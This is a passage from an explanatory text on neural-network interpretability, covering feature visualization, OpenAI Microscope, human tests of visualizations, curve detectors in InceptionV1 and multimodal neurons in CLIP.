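|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
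| 1 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 2.0 |

The result is a bright pixel between two dark ones, the best possible input for this neuron. For a neuron in a deeper layer, the gradient depends on the current image, so the program has to recompute it at every step. In *Feature Visualization*, Chris Olah, Alexander Mordvintsev and Ludwig Schubert took 2,560 steps per image.

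"Feature Visualization" usually maximized the activation of a whole channel, but the same procedure works for a class logit or a combination of neurons. For example, maximizing the sum of a "black and white" neuron and a "mosaic" neuron gave a black and white mosaic. So the method can show what activates a given direction, but someone has to choose the direction first.

"Feature Visualization" favors generating images over the simpler method of searching a collection for the photographs that activate the neuron most. A photograph contains both the cause of the response and whatever happens to accompany it, such as the meadow around a cow, whereas a generated image should contain only what raises the activation. Critics later tested this claim.

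### Why the plain method produces noise

Plain gradient ascent works poorly on a real network because it produces an image full of fine, meaningless patterns that strongly excite the neuron but never occur in photographs. *Feature Visualization* relates these patterns to adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes that cause a network to make mistakes. Layers that skip positions or merge neighbouring ones seem to be part of the cause. They make some pixels influence the neuron more than others, which gives the gradient a checkerboard pattern that the program repeatedly adds to the image.

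The remedy is to put restrictions on the image, called regularizers. Penalizing differences between neighbouring pixels or blurring the image at each step reduces noise, but it also weakens real edges. Another method is to shift, rotate and resize the image slightly at random before each step, so that shapes still activate the neuron but patterns that depend on exact pixel positions don't. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert shifted their images by up to 16 pixels and then by up to 8 more, rotated them by up to 5 degrees and changed their size by up to 5%.

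They also had the program adjust wave patterns instead of pixels. Any image is a sum of such patterns, some coarse (low frequency) and some fine (high frequency). The program adjusted their strengths, rescaled so that the fine ones did not dominate. The pictures improved and developed faster, but the three could not tell whether the change only sped up the search or also led it to different images.

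A stronger restriction is to train a second network on photographs and search only among the images it can produce. This gives the most realistic pictures, but a viewer can no longer tell which details come from the neuron and which from the second network. The search produces noise if it is unrestricted, while the strongest restriction limits it to existing photographs and brings back their misleading coincidences. Every feature visualization therefore depends on both the neuron and the chosen regularizer.

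### Several images for one neuron

A single image can also mislead because a neuron may respond to several things. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert dealt with this by generating a batch of images together and adding a diversity term to the objective. For each image they computed a table G with the entries

G<sub>ij</sub> = Σ<sub>p</sub> a<sub>i</sub>(p) a<sub>j</sub>(p),

where a<sub>i</sub>(p) is the activation of neuron i at position p. An entry is large if neurons i and j are active in the same places, wherever those are, so the table describes the style of an image and not its layout. The program then maximizes the chosen neuron's activation and minimizes the similarity between the tables of every two images.

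For one neuron, the plain method produced what looked like the top of a dog's head, with two eyes. Some of the diverse images had no eyes, which suggested that the neuron responds mainly to fur. The photographs that activated it most supported this, and included a spoon with a similar colour and texture. Diverse images can also reveal that a neuron is polysemantic. For example, one neuron's images showed cats, foxes and cars. However, the diversity term can introduce irrelevant details, such as stray eyes, because it pushes the images to differ.

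### OpenAI Microscope

An appendix to *Feature Visualization* shows the channels of InceptionV1 from layer 3a to layer 5b. In April 2020 OpenAI extended the idea to a small set of well-known image networks, including AlexNet and InceptionV1, with its Microscope website. OpenAI's announcement mentions eight networks in one place and nine in another, while VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches Microscope to visualize the neurons in popular machine learning models* counted nine networks and millions of images. For the units it covered, Microscope offered feature visualizations, the dataset images that activated them most and, as InfoQ (2020) reported, plots of their responses to families of synthetic images.

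Each neuron had its own link, so that researchers could check one another's claims. In OpenAI's example, someone says that neuron 447 in layer 4c of InceptionV1 detects cars and that the network builds it from a wheel detector and a window detector in the previous layer. With links to all three neurons, a colleague can look at them within seconds and disagree. The links also identify the network a claim is about, which had been a source of confusion because five versions of InceptionV1 were in circulation. The site's makers wanted "persistent, shared artifacts" for long-term comparison (quoted in The Next Web, 2020).

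Visualizing a whole network can take hundreds of hours on graphics processors, and Microscope's makers did this once for everyone. They reported that looking up a neuron now took seconds instead of minutes, and said this speed had been essential for discovering features they had not expected.

Microscope is an unusual inventory because it gives each neuron an address and a set of pictures but leaves the name to the reader. It avoids wrong labels in this way, though a reader who misinterprets the pictures can still supply one. It also catalogues neurons and not directions, so it has no natural place for a feature that the network spreads over many neurons. (Neuronpedia, a later website, has pages for dictionary features.)

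### High-low frequency detectors

OpenAI's example of an unexpected discovery was the high-low frequency detector, the kind of neuron from *Zoom In* that responds where a coarse pattern meets fine detail. In *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, Schubert, Voss and colleagues (2021) found fifteen of them in layer mixed3a of InceptionV1. They are a good test for a method without a list because Broden has no label for what they detect.

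All the generated images showed a contrast between fine and coarse patterns, even when a diversity term pushed them to differ. The top photographs often contained a sharp object in front of a blurred background, such as the feathers on a hummingbird's head. But they also included a music player with a brushed metal case around a smooth screen, and watermark text. So these neurons do not simply detect the edges of objects.

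Schubert and colleagues then made artificial images with a fine wave pattern on one side and a coarse one on the other. They rotated the boundary and varied the difference between the two frequencies. Each neuron responded only to a limited range of orientations, and together they covered the full 360 degrees. This test is stronger than looking at top images because the researchers decided in advance what to vary, and the neurons might not have responded as expected.

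Next they examined how the network builds these detectors from earlier layers. The strongest weights into each detector came from two groups of neurons, one for fine textures and one for coarse ones. Where one group raised the detector's activation, the other lowered it. To confirm the grouping, they used a form of non-negative matrix factorization, which approximates a large table of weights by a few simple patterns. With two patterns, or factors, the weight from earlier neuron i at position p is approximately

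w<sub>ip</sub> ≈ h<sub>i</sub>s<sub>p</sub> + l<sub>i</sub>t<sub>p</sub>.

Here h<sub>i</sub> and l<sub>i</sub> state how much neuron i belongs to each factor, and neither can be negative. The numbers s<sub>p</sub> and t<sub>p</sub> describe the spatial arrangement of the factors and can have either sign. An invented detector for coarse patterns on the left and fine ones on the right might have these weights:

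| Earlier neuron | Weight on the left | Weight on the right | h | l |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine mesh | −2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Fur | −1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Clear sky | 2 | −2 | 0 | 2 |
| Blur | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |

The first factor has the arrangement s = (−1, 1), and the second has t = (1, −1). For fur on the right, the formula gives 1 × 1 + 0 × (−1) = 1, as in the table.

The researcher chooses the number of factors, so the factorization does not prove that there are exactly two groups. But each factor is also a direction in the earlier layer, so researchers can test it like a neuron. Schubert and colleagues did this with images that each contained only one frequency. One factor responded to fine patterns and the other to coarse ones, mostly regardless of rotation. The network therefore seems to build each detector from two factors that have no orientation of their own, and the detector's orientation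 comes from how they are arranged. This account leaves some details unexplained. For example, one earlier neuron already detects contrasts between textures, but the factorization treats it as just another part of the fine-pattern factor.

The weights into the next layer suggest that the detectors help the network find boundaries. Of the 20 neurons in that layer most strongly connected to them, eight help to detect boundaries, and these eight mostly ignore which side has the finer pattern. The group did not switch the detectors off to measure the effect.

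Similar detectors appeared in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50, always between 29% and 33% of the way through the network. Factorizing the weights in AlexNet, InceptionV3 and ResNetV2-50 again gave one fine and one coarse factor. These results make it unlikely that the feature is an accident of one training run, or that the two factors result only from InceptionV1's design, where a narrow intermediate step does something similar to the factorization. An AlexNet trained on places instead of objects also had some candidate detectors.

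The images were essential for finding this feature, but the artificial stimuli and the weights provide at least as much of the evidence for it. Researchers studying curve detectors used a more demanding version of the same combination of tests.

### Do the images help people predict activations?

Few neurons receive this much attention, and for most of them a viewer has only the pictures. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) measured how much people learn from such pictures. Participants saw example images that strongly excited a neuron in InceptionV1 and others that excited it least, then chose which of two new photographs would excite it more. In the first experiment, ten people chose correctly 82% of the time when the examples were generated images and 92% of the time when they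 were photographs, where guessing would give 50%. They also answered almost four seconds faster with photographs.

A second experiment with 23 people confirmed this order. Experts did no better than lay people, and neurons that *Feature Visualization* had presented as especially clear gave only slightly better results than random ones. Scores were lower with just one reference image, at 64% for a generated image and 73% for a photograph.

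The test may favour photographs, since the two new images were also photographs with extreme activations. Borowski and colleagues reply that people want to understand how networks treat natural images. That is fair, but it doesn't settle whether generated images have the advantage originally claimed for them, which was that they separate what causes a neuron to activate from what merely coincides with it.

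Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) designed a test for that in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They took a photograph that strongly excites a neuron and made two copies, each with a square patch covering a different area. One patch reduced the activation as much as possible, and the other as little as possible. Someone who knows what causes the response should be able to tell which copy still excites the neuron.

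People recruited online chose correctly 60% of the time without reference images and 67% with generated ones. Photographs, partly blurred photographs and a mixture of photographs and generated images all gave 66 to 67%. The two first authors took the test themselves and did only slightly better. Always choosing the copy in which the main object was less covered would have given 63%. Generated images therefore helped a little, but no more than photographs, and combining the two, as *Feature Visualization* recommends, did not help further. The patches had a fixed size and shape, so they could not always isolate the relevant detail.

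These tests used a network from 2014. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) compared nine networks, the largest with about 13 times as many parameters as InceptionV1. They collected more than 130,000 responses on 767 units. None of the newer networks was easier to understand than InceptionV1, and photographs beat generated images in every network where the group tested both. The group did not test generated images for the two vision transformers, a newer kind of image network, because researchers had no generally accepted way to generate them. Researchers had also tuned the visualization method mainly on InceptionV1, which complicates the comparison. The group adjusted the most important settings for each of the other networks but could not redesign the method.

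Their most worrying result came from using slightly less extreme test images. In the main experiment, people had to tell the photographs in a large collection that activated a neuron most from those that activated it least. For two networks, Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test with photographs from around the 99th percentile of the neuron's activations. Performance dropped sharply with photographs as references and fell close to chance with generated images. Both kinds of reference show only the extreme end of a neuron's range, much as a Network Dissection label describes only the top 0.5% of its activations, and people seem unable to work out from them how the neuron responds over the rest of its range.

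### Pictures that do not match the behaviour

The human studies do not settle whether the pictures are accurate but hard to interpret, or wrong. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) showed that the pictures can be wrong. They modified InceptionV1 so that the visualizations of its output neurons showed whatever they wanted, such as the Mona Lisa, while accuracy on photographs fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. In another network, they made all 512 neurons of a layer produce nearly the same picture with no loss of accuracy. This is possible because generated images differ so much from photographs that a network can treat the two differently. An outside auditor therefore cannot rely on feature visualizations of a network that someone else supplies.

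Most networks contain no such trick, so Geirhos and colleagues also examined an unmodified InceptionV1. They generated an image for each class and compared the activations it caused in every layer with those caused by photographs of the same class. On their scale, 1 means the activations are as similar as those for two photographs of the same class, and 0 means they are as similar as those for photographs of different classes. The similarity was close to 0 for the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third.

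This weakens the causal argument for feature visualization. Each change to the generated image raises the neuron's activation, but it may do so through a different path in the network than photographs do. However, the test covered only output neurons, whose images depend on every layer of the network. It does not show how misleading the images are for an early neuron, such as a high-low frequency detector.

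The group also proved that this approach has no general guarantee of working. Suppose one neuron responds most to a certain picture of a dog and almost as strongly to any other dog. A second neuron could respond most to the same picture but almost as strongly to car wheels. A viewer who sees only that picture cannot tell the two neurons apart. The proof shows that even a viewer who knows exactly which images activate a neuron most and least cannot always predict whether its activation for a new image will be closer to the maximum or the minimum. This holds for neural networks in general and even for some much simpler kinds of function.

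A guarantee is a demanding standard, since trained networks are not arbitrary functions, and participants in the study by Borowski and colleagues did much better than chance. But the theorem is consistent with the steep drop that Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel found when they moved away from the extremes. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualization to explore, not to confirm, and always with other methods. The work on high-low frequency detectors had in effect done this two years earlier.

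### Newer methods

Other researchers responded by trying to make better images. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023) introduced MACO, a method for large, modern networks, where the older technique works poorly. It keeps the strength of each wave pattern in the image constant and changes only the waves' positions, which keeps the result closer to a natural image. Its developers also adopted the critics' standard of evidence. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes an experiment in which people do the hidden-patch task with MACO images, older visualizations or no visualizations.

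Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025), in *VITAL*, still found that existing methods often produce repetitive patterns and unrecognizable images. They address this by matching the statistics of the generated image to those of real ones. Both methods move towards the photographic end of the range of regularizers, where *Feature Visualization* warned of misleading correlations. A more natural picture is easier to read but not necessarily more faithful to the neuron. Geirhos and colleagues proposed their layer-by-layer comparison for testing such methods, and it would be a reasonable check on any of them.

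Researchers have also applied feature visualization to learned directions instead of neurons. *SALVE* (2025) starts from noise, penalizes differences between neighbouring pixels and applies random transformations, much as in 2017, but it maximizes the activation of a feature from a sparse autoencoder. The resulting picture still shows only what activates that feature most.

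## What it takes to show that a neuron detects curves

Generated images and top photographs show only what activates a neuron most strongly, so researchers also have to measure how it responds to other images. In one of the most thorough attempts, a group at OpenAI spent months studying ten neurons in InceptionV1 that respond to curved lines, and finally tried to build replacements by hand.

### The claims of *Zoom In*

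The work belonged to a programme that Olah and colleagues set out in *Zoom In* in March 2020. They made three claims about neural networks:

1. Features are the basic units of a network. They correspond to directions, and people can study and understand them rigorously.
2. Weights connect features into circuits, which people can also study and understand.
3. Similar features and circuits form in different networks, even when the networks learn different tasks. The group called this universality.

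The claims were deliberately speculative. Olah and colleagues compared them with three claims about cells that the biologist Theodor Schwann made in 1839. Two of Schwann's claims are still part of modern cell theory, but the third, about how cells form, was badly wrong.

Understanding a circuit requires understanding the features it connects. A weight of 0.8 between two neurons means little until we know what both neurons respond to. Olah (2020), in *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, compared the task to reading a program full of variables such as "is_curve" and "is_dog" without knowing their definitions.

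If universality holds, researchers could draw up a "periodic table of visual features" once and use it for many networks, rather than starting again with each one. Olah and colleagues admitted that their evidence for it was anecdotal. They had seen curve detectors in several other image networks, including AlexNet, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50. But Olah mentioned that some networks trained to play Atari games seemed to mostly lack understandable features.

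The curve study was meant to help settle a dispute about the first claim. Many researchers thought it almost obvious that some neurons are meaningful. Others thought that networks rely mainly on texture or on patterns people cannot perceive, that meaningful neurons matter less than the rest, or that earlier researchers had misread the neurons. Olah's list of sceptical work includes Morcos et al. (2018) and Ilyas et al. (2019).

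Curves suited this dispute because they are an intermediate case. Hardly anyone doubts that networks detect edges, but many people doubt that they detect ears or faces. Curves are also easy to draw, so researchers can make as many test images as they like. Only a few layers separate the curve neurons from the pixels, so researchers can feasibly trace every connection back to the input.

### Four things "detects curves" can mean

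Nick Cammarata and others in the OpenAI group published their study of the neurons' behaviour in 2020. They suspected that people who argue about whether a neuron detects something often have different claims in mind, so they distinguished four such claims.

| Claim | Meaning | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Causality | The neuron responds to curves and not to something that tends to accompany them | Generated images, and pictures of what drove each response |
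| Generality | It responds to curves of many sizes, colours and textures | Artificial curves |
| Purity | It has no meaningful second function | Labelled images from the whole range of activations, and the weights |
| Family | Together, the curve neurons cover every orientation | Rotated photographs and artificial curves |

The generated images are the weakest of these. They always showed curves, even with a diversity term. This is good evidence against a second function as strong as curve detection, but not against a weaker one.

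### The whole range of one neuron

Some tests needed a lot of manual work, so the group ran them on a single neuron, 3b:379 (neuron 379 in layer mixed3b). Its weighted sum, before negative values are set to zero, averages about −200 and is positive in only 11% of cases. Above zero, the number of cases falls exponentially as the activation rises.

The group looked at random images from every part of this distribution. The strongest activations came from curves that resembled the generated picture, and weak ones came from imperfect curves that were, for example, too flat or slightly rotated. Sums near zero mostly came from straight lines and images without arcs. The most negative sums came from curves turned more than 45 degrees away from the neuron's preferred orientation. The top images alone could not have shown this graded response, which a curve detector should have.

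Many of the photographs that activate 3b:379 most strongly are of clocks, so a person who saw only these might well have mistaken it for a clock detector. The activation is a single number for a whole image patch, so it doesn't show which part of the clock caused it.

To find the cause, the group used the weights. The neuron's weighted sum is

z = b + Σ<sub>i</sub> w<sub>i</sub>a<sub>i</sub>,

where a<sub>i</sub> is the activation of neuron i in the previous layer, w<sub>i</sub> is its weight and b is a constant. Each earlier neuron therefore contributes exactly w<sub>i</sub>a<sub>i</sub>. The group treated the list of contributions as a direction and generated an image for it, which shows what the neuron was responding to in that particular photograph. The images showed curves. (Attribution graphs for language models later extended this kind of accounting over many layers.)

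Cammarata then sorted more than 800 images by hand, without seeing the activations, into curves, imperfect curves, unrelated images and curves facing another way. The sample contained a fixed number of images from each band of activation, and the labels separated cleanly by activation. Cammarata labelled some images that excited the neuron as unrelated, but pictures of the contributions to the neuron's activation revealed faint curves in many of them. Cammarata had found such curves hard to judge because looking at hundreds of similar shapes produces afterimages.

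The group concluded that the neuron sometimes detects curves better than a person does. That may be right, but the second look at the images was not blind, and someone who knows that a curve neuron responded to an image will more readily accept a faint arc as a curve.

Equal sampling also overrepresents strong activations. When the neuron responds at all, it usually responds weakly, and the unrelated images appear among these weak responses. The group therefore asked how much each kind of image contributes to the neuron's total output. Suppose a neuron outputs 0 at 890 positions, 10 at 100 positions and 100 at the remaining 10. The strong responses occur at only 1% of positions but supply half of the total output (1,000 of 2,000).

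For 3b:379, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the total. The group considered this figure conservative and attributed the rest to labelling errors and noisy images. It is still much lower than the near-perfect share among the top images. How much the other 45% matters depends on later layers. If a layer passes on only the largest activation in each neighbourhood, for example, weak responses often have no effect.

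### Why the group did not measure recall

All these figures describe what the neuron responds to. They don't measure recall, the share of all curves that activate it. The group deliberately gave no figure for recall, because clear curves are rare and the neuron is usually silent, so a few labelling errors would make the estimate unreliable.

Suppose a million positions include 10,000 real curves in the right orientation, and a neuron responds to every one of them and is silent at 890,000 other positions. If the person labelling the images wrongly marks 1% of the silent positions as curves, the neuron appears to have missed 8,900 curves. Its measured recall is then 10,000 out of 18,900, or 53%, although its true recall is 100%.

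This is a fair reason, but nobody knows how many curves in ordinary photographs 3b:379 fails to detect. Network Dissection's IoU score, by contrast, penalizes a neuron for the labelled pixels it misses.

### Drawing the stimuli

Photographs contain almost every kind of curve, but the curves aren't labeled by radius or orientation. The group therefore drew its own curves and varied these properties one at a time, as neuroscientists do when studying animal vision. Other researchers had already tested artificial neurons this way. *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network* describes many units whose response to the curvature of an object's boundary approaches that of well-studied neurons in V4, a visual area of the primate brain.

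The best simple drawings raised a curve neuron's activation to as much as 24 standard deviations above its average for photographs. Colour, brightness and whether the shape was filled in made little difference. The neurons also responded to curves with a wide range of radii, and partially to straight edges in a narrow band of orientations, which can be seen as curves with an infinite radius.

The response to edges suggested that the neurons might respond to any shape with the right orientation, rather than to curves specifically. To test this, the group drew angles made of two straight lines. An angle excited a neuron when one of its sides lined up with part of the neuron's preferred curve, and most strongly when the whole angle came closest to that curve. The group then rounded the corner step by step, and the strongest response rose with each step, which would not happen if the neuron only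 detected oriented edges. So orientation matters, but roundness adds to the response.

To test the family claim, the group took photographs that excited one neuron and rotated them. As the first neuron's response faded, the neuron for the next orientation responded more strongly, and each had a bell-shaped response around its preferred orientation. Tests with artificial curves showed two large gaps in the range of orientations and some smaller ones. Other neurons in the layer, which respond to curves in two different orientations, help to fill these gaps. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports that sparse autoencoders find additional curve detectors in the gaps. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) treats both the neurons and the autoencoder features as fragments of one continuous representation of orientation.

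InceptionV1 has curve neurons in four successive layers, but in the last of these, 4a, the label "curve detector" can be misleading. Neuron 4a:406 looks like a detector for upward-facing curves with confusing responses at two other angles. In photographs, it responds to the tops of cups and pans seen at a slant, so "tilted circle" is a better name. The group called the choice of name partly subjective, because 4a is where the network moves from abstract shapes to objects.

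### Reading the detector off its weights

Behavioural tests cannot cover every possible image. The weights offer a different kind of evidence because they show how the network computes a neuron's response. In *Curve Circuits* (2021), Cammarata and five colleagues used the weights to explain the same ten neurons.

The curve detectors are built mainly from line detectors and simpler curve detectors in the previous layer. These early curve neurons respond to their preferred orientation but also, weakly, to curves facing the opposite way. The group called these weak responses echoes. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues had already described how an early curve neuron connects to a later one through a 5 × 5 grid of weights, one for each relative position. If the two neurons prefer similar orientations, the positive weights form a curve, so the later neuron adds up evidence for small pieces of curve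 along the whole arc. If they prefer opposite orientations, the weights along the arc are negative.

A simplified version uses three positions along an arc and invented activations. The weights are 1 for early neurons with the same orientation and −1 for those with the opposite orientation.

| Input | Same orientation | Opposite orientation | Sum | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching curve | 2, 3, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 4 |
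| Short piece of it | 0, 3, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Straight line | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Opposite curve | 1, 1, 1 | 2, 3, 2 | −4 | 0 |

The early neurons respond weakly to the opposite curve, but the negative weights remove this echo here, so the later neuron does not respond to it at all. The sums also follow the order the group found in photographs, with good curves highest, straight lines near zero and opposing curves below zero.

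The full circuit starts at the pixels, with a first layer of Gabor filters that respond to edges and stripes at particular angles. The network combines these filters into rough line detectors, then into proper line detectors and early curve detectors, and finally into curve detectors. The circuit has about 50,000 weights, but many are rotated copies of each other, because the ten curve neurons work in nearly the same way at different angles. *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) compares this to finding the same function repeated throughout a program, since a reader who recognizes the copies has to understand the function only once.

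This account leaves out each curve neuron's long tail of small weights, whose role Olah and colleagues did not understand. It also ignores a cut-off at zero between two steps of the network, because the published 5 × 5 grids multiply those steps together. The group saw no sign in the weights that anything other than curves would activate the neurons. That is evidence that the neurons respond only to curves, though many small weights could in principle combine to make them respond to something else.

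### Building the neurons by hand

If the group understood the algorithm, they should have been able to write it down. So Cammarata and Olah built a blank network and set its weights from their description of the circuit, without copying InceptionV1's weights. A small Python program filled in the weights for hundreds of neurons across five layers.

They then showed the same artificial curves to both networks. The hand-made neurons responded approximately like the natural ones over a range of radii and orientations. Rabiza (2024), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, takes this as a sign that the group had divided the mechanism into the right parts, because reassembling those parts reproduced the behaviour. According to *200 COP in MI*, a list of open problems in the field, putting the hand-coded neurons into the original network, InceptionV1, mostly recovered its original performance.

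Few claims about a neuron have passed a comparable test. Neurons built from a wrong account of the weights would probably not work, whereas a wrong label can still fit many top images. The match was only approximate, and it was closest for the properties that the group had set out to reproduce. The hand-made neurons handled changes in colour and texture less well than the originals. Some of the small weights that the description omits may explain the difference.

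A curve detector should also be useful to later neurons. Olah and colleagues found that the next layers use curve neurons to build detectors for circles, spirals and three-dimensional shapes. *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022) examined a circle detector by removing weights while preserving the neuron's response to chosen images. The detector used separate sets of weights for arcs at different rotations, but the same set for arcs of different sizes at the same rotation. This is roughly what one would expect if the network builds circle detectors from curve neurons that each respond to a particular orientation across a range of radii.

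### What the standard costs

The group had expected to understand the curve family in a week, but it took months. At that rate, nobody could examine every neuron in InceptionV1, let alone those of a large language model. Rabiza discusses a related doubt from the philosopher Kathleen Creel, who argued in 2020 that a map of a network's parts would not be enough to make it transparent, because the parts are so small, simple and numerous. Rabiza replies that researchers can use larger units, such as the curve circuit. In the early layers, they can also group neurons that detect rotated copies of the same feature. But Olah, Cammarata and colleagues found that these rotated families become less prominent in the middle of the network, so grouping saves less work as the features become harder to understand.

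Cammarata's group argued that most neurons do not need months of work, because generated images and photographs usually reveal a neuron's main function within seconds, as they had with the curve neurons. That first impression of the curve neurons was right, but the group knows this only because it did the slow work afterwards, and a quick look at 4a:406 would have suggested the wrong name.

Even the slow work left some of the neurons' behaviour unexplained. Barely visible changes to a drawn curve could move a neuron's activation by several standard deviations. The group called the neurons fragile and expected that other changes to the pixels could be even more disruptive. The neurons also respond to short lines that stick out from a curve at right angles, like the teeth of a comb. This may reflect wheel spokes and the marks on clock faces, or it may be a side effect of how the network builds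 the detectors. The group did not favour either explanation. "Responds to curves" therefore describes these neurons well on ordinary images but leaves out some of their behaviour.

### Were the examples too easy?

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues chose to study curves because they were tractable, so the ten neurons were not a random sample. For their published diagrams of the weights between early and late curve neurons, they picked four neurons with clean weights and even spacing. They disclosed these choices and added that researchers doing this kind of qualitative work should always worry about fooling themselves.

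Most of InceptionV1's neurons were less well understood than the good cases. According to Olah's talk, the group understood about 3,000 of the 10,000 neurons "quite well", including about 80% of those in the early layers. The early layers have only about 1,000 neurons, so the share was roughly a quarter in the rest of the network.

The best reply to the charge of hand-picking is a successful prediction. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues trained a new network in which half the neurons had to come in 16 rotated copies. If curve detectors and other rotated families were real features of vision and not just a pattern the researchers had read into InceptionV1, the new network should learn them too. It learned curve detectors, along with detectors for boundaries, sharp bumps and the direction of fur. The design guaranteed the rotated copies but not what they would detect, so the prediction could have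 failed. The test was lenient, though, because the same group decided which features counted as matches, and it concerned the early, rotating features that the group already understood best.

Another reply is that claims about circuits are easy to refute if they are false. Anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of editing it. When Olah's group removed a detector for right-facing animal heads and necks, the network began to misclassify animals facing right. That detector is in a later layer than the curve detectors, so the method is not limited to simple shapes.

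*Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) attributes the limited success of the early circuits work in later layers to the number of polysemantic neurons. Olah and colleagues had explained that these neurons are an obstacle because, when a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the network has a single weight for 25 possible connections between meanings.

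## Abstract concepts in CLIP, and the ones no neuron held

InceptionV1, the network with the curve detectors, learned from a fixed set of object classes, whereas CLIP learned from captions. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021), members of the same OpenAI group, reported CLIP neurons for public figures, parts of the world, emotions and brands. They also came across a concept that CLIP could recognise but for which they could find no neuron.

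### Learning from captions

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million pictures from the internet, each with its accompanying text. CLIP has two sides. The vision side turns a picture into a list of numbers u, and the language side turns a caption into a list v of the same length. The similarity of the two is

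sim = (u · v) / (|u| |v|),

which is 1 if u and v point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Each training step uses 32,768 pictures and their captions, which makes about a billion possible pairings. Training raises the similarity of the 32,768 correct pairs and lowers it for the rest. To use CLIP as a classifier, one writes a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and picks the caption most similar to the picture.

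Suppose two of the photographs show men at microphones, and their captions name different politicians. Recognising the men helps match each photograph to its caption, but the labels "man" and "microphone" don't help because they fit both. Captions also mention places, moods, holidays and companies, so training rewards features for all of these.

Radford and colleagues collected CLIP's training pictures using a list of 500,000 search queries, which they drew mainly from common words in the English Wikipedia and the titles of its much-searched articles. They looked for pictures whose accompanying text contained any of these queries. The list influenced what CLIP could learn about, but it didn't determine which features would form or where.

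### Neurons that respond to pictures and words

A multimodal neuron responds to the same subject in different forms, such as photographs, drawings and written words. One neuron in CLIP responds to photographs of people in Spider-Man costumes, comic-book drawings of the character, real spiders and a picture of the word "spider". For comparison, Goh and colleagues chose a neuron in InceptionV1 that detects people. It responds to photographs of faces, but not significantly to drawings of faces or to text.

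The name comes from neuroscience. In 2005 Quiroga and colleagues described neurons in the human brain that respond to one person, such as the actress Halle Berry, whether the patient sees a photograph, a sketch or her written name. The neurons in CLIP also respond, more weakly, to related things. An Obama neuron responds to Michelle Obama, and a "morning" neuron responds to pictures of breakfast. Goh and colleagues therefore compared these neurons to topics rather than to detectors for a single object.

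The researchers mainly studied the last convolutional layer of the vision side of a mid-sized CLIP model, which has about 2,560 neurons. For each neuron, they looked at generated images, the photographs that activated it most, and the English words that activated it most when written out as pictures. In a sample of 50 neurons, they judged 76% interpretable and 18% polysemantic, and could not make sense of the other 6%. Because the sample was so small, the 95% confidence interval for the 76% figure runs from 64% to 88%. The judgements also rest mostly on extreme responses, which had already proved a poor guide to a neuron's behavior over the rest of its range.

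OpenAI added the layer's neurons to Microscope. Many have no counterpart in Broden. By a conservative estimate, about 4% of the neurons represent a region of the world. These respond to the region's place names, architecture, clothing, wildlife and the faces of its most common ethnic group, and many also respond to the corresponding part of an unlabelled world map.

### Generating one kind of image at a time

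Such neurons are difficult for ordinary feature visualization, which tends to blend a neuron's different subjects into one confusing image or to show only one of them. Goh and colleagues introduced faceted feature visualization, which steers the image towards a chosen theme, such as faces, text, logos or architecture. They collect pictures of the theme and train a linear probe to distinguish them from ordinary pictures by the activations in an earlier layer. The program then maximizes

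f(g(x)) + w · (g(x) ⊙ ∇f(g(x))),

where g(x) lists the activations of the earlier layer for image x, f turns these into the activation of the neuron under study, and w contains the probe's weights. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying two lists entry by entry, so the bracket estimates how much each earlier neuron contributes. If an earlier neuron for eyes contributes 3 and one for letters contributes 2, a face probe with weights 1 and −1 adds 3 − 2 = 1 to the score. The program can raise this by drawing clearer eyes and removing letters.

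For emotion neurons, the face theme produced smiling, crying and wide-eyed faces, which are much easier to interpret than a blend. But the probe, like a concept activation vector, is derived from examples that a person collects. The method therefore depends once again on a short list of human concepts, and it can miss a neuron's response to something outside the chosen themes.

### The Trump neuron and the East Africa neuron

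Goh and colleagues studied a few neurons over their whole range of activation, as the group had done with curve detectors. For a neuron that responds to Donald Trump, they collected about 650 images across its activation levels and sorted them by hand into categories. Over 90% of the images that raised the activation more than 30 standard deviations above zero were related to Trump. Photographs of people who had worked closely with him, such as Mike Pence and Steve Bannon, produced weaker responses.

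The lowest values came from pictures of some musicians, the video game Fortnite, Martin Luther King Jr. and rainbow flags. Only four images in the sample were about black or gay rights, so the group searched the web for both subjects and took the top ten results for each without looking at their activations. Most of these had values three to six standard deviations below zero. Later layers receive only a zero in all these cases, so the results mainly describe how the network computes the neuron's activation.

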